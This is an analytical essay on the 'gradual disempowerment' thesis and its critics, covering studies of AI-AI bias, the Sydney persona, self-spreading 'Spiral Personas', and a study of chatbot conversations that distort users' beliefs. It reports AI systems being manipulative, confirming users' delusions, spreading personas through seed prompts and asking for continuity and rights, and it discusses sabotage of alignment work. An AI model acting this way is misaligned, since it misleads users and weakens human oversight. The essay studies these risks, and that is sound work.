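People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. AI systems can offer patient companionship, teaching and something like therapy at any hour. They also produce songs and stories cheaply and adapt them to each person's taste. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it may find themselves left out. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

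Human culture might flourish even as it lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems might produce a culture that people couldn't understand, or use people as a resource in ideological conflicts that those people barely grasped.

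### Whether language models prefer each other's writing

If AI systems are to select among ideas, it matters whether their preferences differ from ours. Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions.

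For the products, the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from each human description. For the papers, they wrote from the full text without its abstract. The same five models then had to recommend one of two items, one with a human description and the other with a model-written one, and saw each pair in both orders. Human research assistants, who didn't know who had written what, made similar choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

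| Model-written text | Chosen by human judges | Chosen by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The product results are the most striking because people and models preferred opposite styles. If sellers copied whichever style sold best, GPT-4's style would become rarer with human shoppers and more common with AI shoppers. For films, people liked the model-written summaries too, so replacing human readers with models would matter much less.

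The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of text, and they were research assistants, not real customers. In the film comparison, the models received only a title and year, so their summaries may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style. All five models are now old.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested that the models might be responding to a familiar style, or to text that was better, without recognising who wrote it. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers take care over their abstracts. They define the bias as the gap between what models choose and what people choose, which doesn't require the models to recognise an author.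 They argue that if model-written text is simply better at persuading models, that is the danger they were investigating.

This reply works for the argument about culture, because it matters little there why the models choose as they do. It is less convincing as evidence of discrimination, because a model might notice useful information that six research assistants missed, and its choice could then serve the customer well.

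*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable preference by each model for its own writing over that of other models. Models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than expected from each text's popularity and each model's general liking for model-written text, with a 95% interval from about −1 to nearly 5 points. The study could have missed a preference of three points or less, but that would be far smaller than the gap between models and people on product descriptions.

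Żatuchin also found that the models often chose between the two texts based on their order rather than their content. In the runs that recorded this, order decided a median of 40% of items. Because the models saw both orders, this mostly pushed their results towards 50%, so it probably hid some of their preference for model-written text.

If different companies' models favoured the same kinds of text, they would tend to put similar pressure on culture everywhere. If each model favoured its own writing, culture might instead split according to which company's model people used. Hiring may be closer to this second case. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied hiring where applicants and employers both use language models. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), they found that a model may systematically prefer résumés it wrote.

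### Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues give an example of a cultural variant that may owe its success partly to machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a personality that called itself Sydney. It was moody and defensive about its identity, and could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it online, and journalists wrote about it. Companies then trained later models on text that included these posts and articles.

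Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models can easily reproduce the Sydney personality. They say that a few lines of prompting make Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behave like Sydney, and that companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this. They think Sydney might be an early cultural strain that spreads because it is easy for machines to represent and reproduce, although it has done little harm so far.

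The evidence for the last step is thin. For the claim about Llama, Kulveit and colleagues cite a pseudonymous source that they date to 2023, but Meta didn't release that model until July 2024. Even if the claim is true, a language model can imitate any character that people have written about at length, and it can play Sherlock Holmes after a few lines of prompting. To show that Sydney suits machines especially well, someone would have to compare it with characters that appear about as often in the training data.

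People also did most of the selecting. Users shared the conversations because they found them funny or alarming, and companies later tried to suppress the personality, as breeders do with unwanted traits. But ordinary gossip and news reporting were enough to carry Sydney from one company's chatbot into another company's model, without anyone having to intend it.

### Personas that spread through their users

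In 2025 some AI personalities appeared to recruit people more actively. Adele Lopez's LessWrong essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) calls them Spiral Personas, after the spirals that feature heavily in their writing. Lopez searched through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found a recurring pattern in which a user reports that their chatbot has "awakened", begins posting mystical texts on its behalf, and may end up posting almost nothing else.

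Many users also help the persona spread. They publish prompts, known as "seeds", that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which contain enough information to recreate a particular persona on another model. Some write manifestos that they hope will enter the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on a ChatGPT version based on GPT-5 and found about half worked.

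She traces most cases to GPT-4o, whose users later campaigned to save it. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and then a surge at the start of April, which she suspects was mainly caused by an update to the model on 27 March. Cases declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. If the withdrawal caused the decline, the personas still depended heavily on one company's decision.

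Lopez's essay is good evidence that such communities existed, but not of how common or harmful they were. She gives no count of cases, and she was looking for accounts that fitted the pattern. She considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs, but says that most cases don't involve psychosis and some seem harmless. She also dates the surge by when people posted, which may be weeks after they began talking to a persona.

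One commenter objected that Lopez's language of parasites obscures why users spread the messages. People who believe that a conscious being is asking for help may do so out of misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that the text can spread in the same way whether or not its claims are true.

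These views are compatible, because users' beliefs explain why they publish a seed and selection explains which seeds are still circulating a year later. But the first commenter is right that we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing what makes people share them.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026), who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, tries to make such predictions. Douglas argues that what spreads is a pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could be sincerely kind even if the pattern behind it harmed people, so we can learn little about the danger from its apparent intentions.

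He expects the harm to depend on how a pattern spreads. A pattern that spreads through a long private relationship with a user does better if the user stays well enough to keep talking. If it spreads through Reddit posts, the user has to function only long enough to post. A pattern that reaches future models through training data depends on people even less, because one person can upload a manifesto and then abandon it. When AI systems pass a pattern directly to one another, nothing selects against harm to people. This reasoning applies the 2025 paper's argument about human hosts to cases that researchers could observe.

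Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop for different routes and audiences. He wrote that if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. He also expected personas to keep asking for continuity and rights while their spirals and symbols changed. A fair test would need the systematic count that Lopez didn't attempt, repeated over time. Even then, a lack of distinct strains might only mean that too few people were involved for selection to have much effect.

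### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has much better numbers on a related question, how often conversations with AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their co-authors are Douglas and Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

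They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their values. Someone who wants to protect a forest might ask Claude to write to the council about it. If the letter misstates their position and they send it anyway, they have acted against their values, even though they could have written it themselves. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment on its own, so a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

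Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mainly measured the potential for such distortions. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received it. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them.

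About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner dozens of times and apparently sent its answers word for word.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed users adopting distorted beliefs and acting on them, and 0.018% showed them acting against their values. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and one summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The true rates may well be higher, since a user who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell Claude.

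The ratings are uncertain. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure would count "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The data also come from one company's product and a single week.

These conversations show a different kind of influence from the one in the 2025 paper. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already believed. In some severe cases it confirmed that users were prophets or the victims of elaborate conspiracies. People have always had such ideas, but friends and relatives often argued with them. A chatbot that agrees can help an idea survive without having invented it. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether these ideas then spread to other people, as Lopez says the Spiral Personas did.

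It also measures something different from influence over society, and a person can have one without the other. A citizen with accurate beliefs and authentic values might live under a government that ignores her, while a powerful minister might let Claude make his moral judgements. Sharma and colleagues connect the two through competition at work. They expect people to compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture could express values that nobody holds.

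Users don't seem to be resisting this. In a separate set of conversations that users had left feedback on, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the change may partly reflect which users chose to leave feedback.

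If developers train new models on such ratings, they may select for the behaviour that produced them. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind used in Anthropic-style training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Users who give a thumbs-up aren't necessarily mistaken, though. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has good reason to be pleased. The study couldn't follow users for long enough to learn whether they stayed pleased.

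## Whether societies would notice and correct the drift

People who enjoy a chatbot that distorts their judgement are unlikely to correct the problem, but other parts of society might. British cotton mills once made money by working young children for very long hours. Campaigners publicised the conditions, and in 1833 Parliament limited the hours and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. Culture and the state corrected the economy then, and perhaps they would do so again if automation made it harmful to people.

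### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that societies would correct the drift, partly because the links between the economy, the state and culture can either help or hinder correction. Mill owners lobbied Parliament, and a rich AI industry could likewise pay for lobbying, advertising and research that made restrictions on it look foolish. A government can use its power over companies to silence critics as well as to protect workers.

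But influence that can serve any end can also serve people. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* made the objection about ownership and tax, pointed out in the comments that the three systems start out serving people fairly well. He asked why they wouldn't help keep one another doing so.

How much influence people lose in total depends on how strongly a loss in one system causes losses in others. If people lose one unit of influence over the economy, and every loss causes a further loss half as large in another system, the losses add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two units. If each further loss is nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total is ten units. If each is at least as large as the one before, the total has no limit. Gains multiply in the same way, so strong links make any change bigger but don't determine its direction. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate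 how strong the links are, so we can't tell whether a small loss would stay small or grow into a large one.

According to "Gradual Disempowerment", the same incentives would push the economy, government and culture in the same direction. A company, a government department and a newspaper can all save money by replacing people with AI, and each has rivals that will do it first.

This matters because three safeguards are much less reliable when one cause can defeat them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each system has a 20% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, all three fail less than 1% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes able to do nearly every job, and that each system then fails 90% of the time. If AI doesn't become that capable, each fails only 2.5% of the time. Each system still has a 20% chance of failing overall, but now all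 three fail nearly 15% of the time. Someone who studied only the economy, or only the state, would see the same 20% in both cases and could easily miss the difference.

Kulveit and his co-authors also think that repairing one system often puts more strain on another. The clearest example is the repair that most people suggest, in which the government taxes AI companies and shares out the money.

### When the state steps in

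Suppose Alder's former buyer and most of her neighbours have lost their wages. The government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every adult a monthly income, which covers her rent and food. The policy has worked, but her income now depends on politicians, and she can't switch to a better payer without emigrating.

The government no longer depends on taxing her wages. Suppose five AI companies supply 90% of its revenue in equal parts. The government would lose 18% of its revenue if one of them moved abroad, but if the buyer moved abroad, it would save the payment it makes to her. Officials who want to keep the money coming in will attend closely to what the five companies want, much as rulers of some oil states have done with oil producers.

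She can still vote, and so can millions of others who want the payments to continue, a powerful group, as pensioners already are. But they now depend on voting for much of the protection that wages, strikes and taxes used to give them. The problem, which began in the economy and moved to the state, then reaches culture, because voters need to know what is happening. If they get their news and advice from AI systems run by the same five companies, their votes may not protect them very well.

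Since 1982 Alaska has run a small version of this experiment by paying its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Alaskans are very attached to the dividend, and it has survived for more than four decades. But in 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor roughly halved it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Most Alaskans could live without half of their dividend because they had other income. The buyer would have no other income, so a cut would hurt her more, but she would also have a much stronger reason to punish a politician who made it.

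Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whether people would keep control of culture. Davidson expects them to keep it for as long as they have most of the money, because they can choose what to watch and read. He also expects that people exploited by AI entertainment would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money. He says these accounts influence American right-wing discussion on Twitter, and even Elon Musk.

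Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences. But owners may want the most profitable output. Another commenter noted that people already produce clickbait for money, and that shareholders of an automated clickbait company would probably not ask it to stop.

A more hopeful reply in the same discussion used the example of Voltaire, whom the French court read although he attacked people like them, perhaps because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make witty writing so plentiful that nobody has to put up with hostile writers to get it. Even if groups favouring human control paid for only 1% of new material, it might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people could choose it because they agreed with it. But people would have to be able to find that 1%, and the companies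 that recommend material to them may not let them.

### The shell game

Kulveit has met these replies many times, and he says that critics often play a shell game, answering a problem in one system by pointing to another. If he says that people will lose economic power, critics say the government will redistribute wealth. When he asks why a government that no longer needs people would do so, they point to democratic institutions and cultural values. When he explains how culture could drift as well, they suggest an economic or political solution. He thinks each answer is reasonable by itself, but each of these systems depends on people being needed.

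He finds this especially common among specialists in one of the systems. An economist's models of wages and taxes may be excellent, but they usually assume a government that enforces contracts and answers to voters. If automation weakens that government, the models may no longer apply.

This is a good reply to anyone who counts on one system to correct the others without checking whether it would still be able to. An economist who relies on redistribution should be able to say why the government would continue it. However, people need only one system to stay sound enough to correct the rest. Kulveit's reply shows that critics haven't yet proved that any system will, but it doesn't show that all of them will fail.

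A defender of the thesis can also repeat this reply forever, since every safeguard depends on something and the defender can always ask what keeps that thing in place. A sceptic in 1800 could have argued in the same way that no democracy would last, because the courts depended on the government, the government on voters, and voters on newspapers owned by rich men. Several democracies have lasted anyway, although Kulveit would say this is because they needed their people.

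The thesis would be easier to refute if Kulveit and colleagues specified how much influence people would lose, in which institutions, at a given level of automation. One LessWrong commenter told them that their essay needed more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims like those about rentier states. Researchers could look for such evidence by following governments as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, and checking whether their policies still change when voters change their minds. If governments that hardly needed their citizens' work went on obeying them for decades, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. But if the thesis is right, the clearest evidence for it would arrive when people were already badly placed to act on it.

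Kulveit explains the resistance he meets by saying that intelligent people's attention tends to shift from his argument to more familiar AI risks, and that jobs and research funding in AI safety reward work on those risks. This may be true, but similar things could be said about anyone who has built a research programme around gradual disempowerment, and we can't tell from either observation who is right.

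### Whether people would fight back

People might also resist directly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave this possibility out. He criticises both the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's accumulative account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, both lean towards technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of an invention as a door that people open and then decide whether to walk through.

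The charge is partly unfair. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses strikes, boycotts and elections at some length and argues that they would lose their force. Jedlička acknowledges that it expects AI-assisted security forces to suppress a revolution. But he is right that it says little about the struggle that would probably come first. In its scenario, people mostly lose influence without organising to stop it, which would be surprising if millions of them were losing their jobs.

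Jedlička gives many historical examples of people who did organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Marx's analysis of industrial society helped inspire movements that changed it. Jedlička expects AI to create similar camps. People whose living depends on the AI industry might defend it, while those who had lost work or independence might form a movement against it. He adds that many workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

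These examples don't show that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. Parliament responded to the textile workers by making frame-breaking punishable by death and sending in thousands of soldiers. The labour movements that won lasting concessions usually did so by threatening to strike, and if Kulveit and his co-authors are right, that threat will stop being effective because institutions will no longer need human workers.

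Resistance therefore has to come early, while people are still needed. Jedlička explains why it might. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Beliefs about AI could have the opposite effect, because if enough people expect machines to replace them, they may stop it from happening. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops, which could happen well before the technology arrives.

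Some resistance has already begun. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. In 2026, AI employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had paused some of their training. New York completed its RAISE Act the same year, and the act will regulate developers of the most advanced models from January 2027.

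This is evidence against the idea that society is passive, but it is weaker evidence that people would resist gradual disempowerment in particular, because the pauses came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Unlike a break-in, a slow fall in the number of beginners that firms hire has no particular date or victim, and people can argue for years about what caused it. The writers' strike is better evidence, since the writers were objecting to their own replacement. They had leverage because studios couldn't make films without them, and employees of AI companies have some because the companies still need researchers. Success by either group would tell us little about what people could do once they had lost that leverage.

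People may also organise to defend AI systems. The users who campaigned to save GPT-4o, for example, opposed a company's decision because they wanted to keep an AI system running. Jedlička expects this kind of attachment to become more common as children grow up with AI toys and tutors. He cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers were away. He thinks other people will feel that such systems limit their freedom and will rebel against them. If both happen at once, society may be too divided to agree on any correction.

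He also objects that the 2025 paper expects much the same outcome everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social security than the United States, and China's government controls both its companies and public debate. Some countries might therefore keep people in charge for much longer than others, and could show the rest how to do it. But generous social security is the kind of repair that makes people more dependent on the state, and a government that tightly controls AI may control its citizens just as tightly. Countries can go their own way only if those that automate fastest don't gain enough wealth or military power to force the others to follow.

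Jedlička also points out that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, which supports the 2025 paper more than it supports his criticism of it. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and one became standard in large part because the Union won the Civil War. Once companies had laid the track, changing it was very expensive. If a country rebuilt its tax office and army around AI, people might recognise the mistake and still find it too expensive to undo.

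Jedlička doesn't say how likely resistance is to succeed, or under what conditions. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee that future ones will succeed. His paper gives good reasons to expect more turbulence than the 2025 paper describes, but people could still end up disempowered.

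*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the 2025 paper's model but questions its assumption that society starts out able to think and function well enough to respond. If people already struggle to agree on basic facts or carry out ordinary reforms, it would take less AI to prevent them from correcting the drift.

### Whether honest AI systems would warn us

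Mill reformers had to find out about conditions for themselves, but people in the future could ask an AI system whether they were losing control and what to do about it. Davidson's main objection rests on this. He points out that a few dozen people lead the governments and companies that matter most in AI. If developers have learned to make AI do what its users want, these leaders will have extremely capable and truthful advisers. If a president's policies were about to make him powerless, an adviser would tell him, and he would have every reason to change them.

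Davidson therefore thinks the danger reduces to one of two other dangers. Either the AI systems are misaligned and fail to warn people or deceive them, or they are aligned and a small group of humans ends up with most of the power. He accepts that this group might gain its power without seizing it, by letting markets and competition make everyone else irrelevant, but he doubts that the group would then lose power too.

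The leaders might each want to slow down but fear that the others wouldn't. Davidson doesn't expect this to be a serious obstacle, because there are few of them and they will face each other repeatedly. Suppose two countries each get 3 points per round if both show restraint and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if a country that races once can expect the other to race from then on, restraint earns at least as many points on average as racing when the chance of another round is at least 50%. At exactly 50%, both average 6 points in total.

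The calculation also shows what could go wrong. If a country could use one round's lead to dominate the other permanently, there might be no next round in which to punish it. Each country also has to be able to tell whether the other has cheated. Davidson raises this problem himself when he tries to make the best case for the 2025 paper. An American AI system could check a Chinese one only by inspecting its code and training data, and China might refuse because the American system could pass on Chinese secrets. China can't establish that the American system is trustworthy without inspecting it in the same way, so neither side can go first.

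Davidson's best case also includes reasons why people might never hear the warning. They may prefer AI systems that flatter them and their political party. Companies might then stop selling the more truthful versions, especially if those versions made the companies look bad, and might come to believe their own reassurances. Others could still warn the public, but people with a stake in the present arrangements would take the warnings as insults. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it unlikely, because AI systems must be truthful wherever people can check their answers, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want truthful advice.

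One of the 2025 paper's co-authors replied in the comments that a leader might understand the warning and carry on anyway. Someone could accept a bargain that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then passed everything he owned to an AI system. If enough people took such bargains, others would have to do the same to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to share the benefits, and there is often no obviously fair way to do that. Another commenter observed that political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers when better ones are available.

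These replies make it plausible that people would fail to act on good advice, but they are less convincing about absolute disempowerment. A president might well ignore a warning about the distant future, but he would be much less likely to ignore a warning that he and his family were about to lose their food supply.

Davidson also thinks people will have time to respond. A sudden AI takeover might be over before anyone could react, but gradual disempowerment would take years, during which people would come to understand it better and have better AI to help them. That is a good reason to expect some correction, but a weaker reason to postpone work on the problem, as Davidson suggests, because the companies and governments that people would need to correct will also build the AI systems giving the advice. Kulveit thinks that by the time such systems exist, weaker AI will already have changed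 those institutions and what they want from AI.

### What "aligned" means

Kulveit's main reply to Davidson was that they were using "aligned" differently. In the common sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI met this standard. In a much more demanding sense, an aligned AI would carry out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought about it carefully. He agrees that AI aligned in that sense would remove the danger.

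Suppose Alder's purchasing agent is aligned in the usual sense. It will answer honestly if a manager asks what automation will do to the town, but it won't refuse to replace the last human buyer, because nobody at Alder wants it to refuse. An agent that served humanity's considered wishes might refuse, or at least look for a way to save money that left the town better off, but no company has an obvious reason to buy such an agent.

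The two sides are closer than they first appear. Gradual disempowerment depends on misaligned AI only if "misaligned" covers any system that serves its owner at society's expense. If the word has its usual, narrower meaning of a system that disobeys or deceives its owner, Kulveit is right that the danger doesn't depend on misalignment. But his reply doesn't fully answer the point about warnings, because an agent aligned in this narrower sense would still tell its owner the truth when asked. Davidson accepted the clarification and said that, with AI aligned in this sense, he would still worry much less about gradual disempowerment than he now does about AI that seeks power.

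The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Kulveit. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if AI is aligned to its users and developers and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks people will voluntarily hand over more and more power, and doubts that humanity would survive for long afterwards. This is a much stronger claim than the 2025 paper defends. On his view, it is even less likely that a well-informed owner would simply stop.

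Davidson also has an argument that doesn't depend on definitions. He thinks a world in which AI is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power may not last. Companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were aligned well enough to make progress, they would produce better-aligned systems, which would make progress even faster. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a concern between these two cases, and he expects that situation to be unstable.

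The co-author who had replied to him doubts that a solution would be enough, because using it may put companies at a disadvantage. If a safer AI system is also slower or less capable, companies that choose it may lose to companies that don't. How much this matters depends on whether safety sets a company back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two equally large companies both grow by 25% a year, and the careful one gives up a tenth of its size at the start to make its AI safe. It will always have about 47% of their combined business. But if safety instead slows its growth to 20% a year, its share falls to 31% after twenty years and to 11% after fifty.

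## What the move from agents to institutions gained and lost

The careful company in that example falls behind even if its rival's AI never disobeys anyone, because competition between companies decides the outcome. Both papers rely on competition, but Hendrycks applies it mainly to AI agents, while Kulveit and colleagues apply it to the institutions that use them.

| Question | Natural-selection argument (2023) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
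|---|---|---|
| What competes? | AI agents | Firms, states and ideas |
| What does competition select? | Traits that get an agent copied or kept in use | Ways of working that need fewer people |
| Must AI be selfish? | Yes, in behaviour if not in intention | No |
| Would obedient AI prevent the loss? | Mostly | No |
| What does loss look like? | AI systems displace people like an invasive species | Institutions keep running but stop serving people |
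| What would refute it? | Over many generations of models, deceptive or power-seeking agents spread no faster than others | Institutions that hardly need people go on serving them for decades |

The row on selfishness needs a qualification, because by Hendrycks's broad definition, a company that grows by replacing its staff is selfish no matter how obedient its software is. The 2025 argument therefore still involves selfishness, but in firms, where most people already expect it.

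### Competition between firms with obedient agents

Suppose an economy has two equally large groups of firms. Cautious firms let AI agents make 20% of their decisions, and bold firms let agents make 80%. Every agent does exactly what its firm wants, hides nothing and accepts being switched off. Agents decide faster and cost less than people, so the bold firms grow by 10% a year and the cautious ones by 2%.

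At the start, agents make 50% of all decisions, weighted by firm size. After ten years, the cautious group is about 1.2 times its original size and the bold group about 2.6 times. Bold firms then make up 68% of the economy, and agents make about 61% of decisions (0.32 × 20% + 0.68 × 80%). After thirty years, bold firms make up 91% of the economy, and agents make about 74% of decisions.

No firm changed its policy in those thirty years, and no agent was selfish. The Price equation describes this change just as well as it described the spread of individual agents. The trait is now the share of decisions that a firm delegates, and fitness is the firm's growth. In the first year, the covariance between the two is 0.012 and average fitness is 1.06, so the average share delegated rises by 0.012 / 1.06, or about 1.1 percentage points.

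Selection alone can't push the average above 80%, because no firm here delegates more than that. Some firm would first have to try a higher level, such as 90%. Imitation can make the average rise faster. If the cautious firms delegated two percentage points more each year and growth rates stayed the same, agents would make 67% of decisions after ten years instead of 61%.

The trend also depends on delegation making firms grow faster. If agents' mistakes destroyed about 7% of the bold firms' business every year, those firms would grow no faster than the cautious ones, and the average would stay at 50%.

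Even if delegation is profitable, the example doesn't show that anyone is worse off. The share of the economy that people direct falls from 50% to 26% over thirty years, but the economy becomes almost ten times as large, so the part they direct grows almost fivefold. This is at most relative disempowerment. An argument for absolute disempowerment would also have to explain why these firms would stop providing what people need.

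### What Hendrycks had already written

Kulveit and colleagues mention Hendrycks in one sentence of a survey of related research, summarising him as arguing that evolution generally favours selfish species, probably including future AI systems, and that this may lead to human extinction. But their own executive summary contains a very similar idea, that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement and those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't. This is differential fitness, and the cautious firms lose out in the same way.

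"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a similar point about states, quoting a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues. According to the article, competition forces states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. A technology that seems beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it helps unequal states compete.

Hendrycks had already described harm from obedient AI. He worried that very helpful systems would leave people enfeebled, as in the film *WALL-E*, where machines look after humans who are too weak to walk. Some of his examples are minor. Many people need Google Maps to get around their own neighbourhood, he says, and two-thirds of the respondents to a 2021 survey couldn't spell "separate". But he also describes a more serious process, in which AI makes the world faster and more complicated while people get less practice at running it, so they have to hand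 over increasingly important decisions. He points out that the AI systems would only be doing what people had told them to.

He also argued that a group can fail to achieve a goal all its members share. In a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, a community can become highly segregated even though everyone in it wants some diversity. Organisations can also work against themselves. In 2010 one part of the US government urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. Hendrycks concluded that steering an AI agent isn't the same as steering the system it belongs to. This conclusion also fits the argument that Kulveit and his co-authors made, and it applies to Alder's town, where every agent follows instructions and nobody can find work.

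The 2023 paper most resembles the 2025 argument in its discussion of reciprocity, which Hendrycks says protects people only while they have something to offer. By the end of the paper he has extended this point from individual AI systems to society at large, and his prediction that "eventually nothing will really depend on us" is very nearly the 2025 thesis.

Still, Hendrycks barely develops the idea. He doesn't ask what governments or employers have needed from people, or how each would behave without it. He hardly has to, because he expects selfish AI systems to cause a disaster anyway. Kulveit and colleagues can't rely on selfish AI, so their argument rests mainly on institutions no longer needing people, and they examine this institution by institution.

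### Earlier combinations of the two ideas

The idea that competition might slowly erode what people value is older than either paper. Bostrom included it in his 2002 survey of existential risks, alongside sudden disasters. He thought this erosion might take a long time, but that people should care about it now because near-term choices could determine whether it happens.

Christiano's 2019 essay contains short versions of both later arguments. The part about measurable goals resembles the 2025 paper. A police force judged by the number of reported crimes can improve its figures by making crimes harder to report. An obedient AI could help it do so much more thoroughly, and the force would serve the public worse. The part about influence-seeking resembles Hendrycks's argument. Christiano compares machine-learning training to economies and ecosystems, all of which can produce "greedy" patterns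 that expand their own influence. He expected those patterns to end in sudden breakdowns, which neither later argument requires.

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell came closer still in a 2023 classification of large-scale risks from AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that one of its scenarios, the "production web", matches their own. In this scenario, companies automate their internal work to act faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals are faster too. People can't agree on when or how much to slow this down. Eventually the automated companies form a closed loop that doesn't need people to make things or buy them, so the companies have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

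The preference for automated partners adds a step missing from the example of the cautious and bold firms. Suppose two suppliers offer Alder identical wiring at the same price. One has human sales staff who answer within two days, and the other has an agent that answers within two seconds. Alder's purchasing agent picks the faster supplier, as its managers would want. If most firms choose this way, people lose business even where their work is just as good, and more and more trade takes place between machines.

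The weak point of the production web is its assumption that the loop closes. Automated firms still have owners, and human owners will presumably want to spend some of their profits on food, houses and other goods. The loop closes only if AI systems keep the profits themselves, or if managers reinvest nearly everything and the owners can't stop them. The dispute about ownership depends on the same conditions, so the production web makes the danger easier to picture but doesn't settle whether people would keep enough economic power to avoid it.

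### Hendrycks's own change of emphasis

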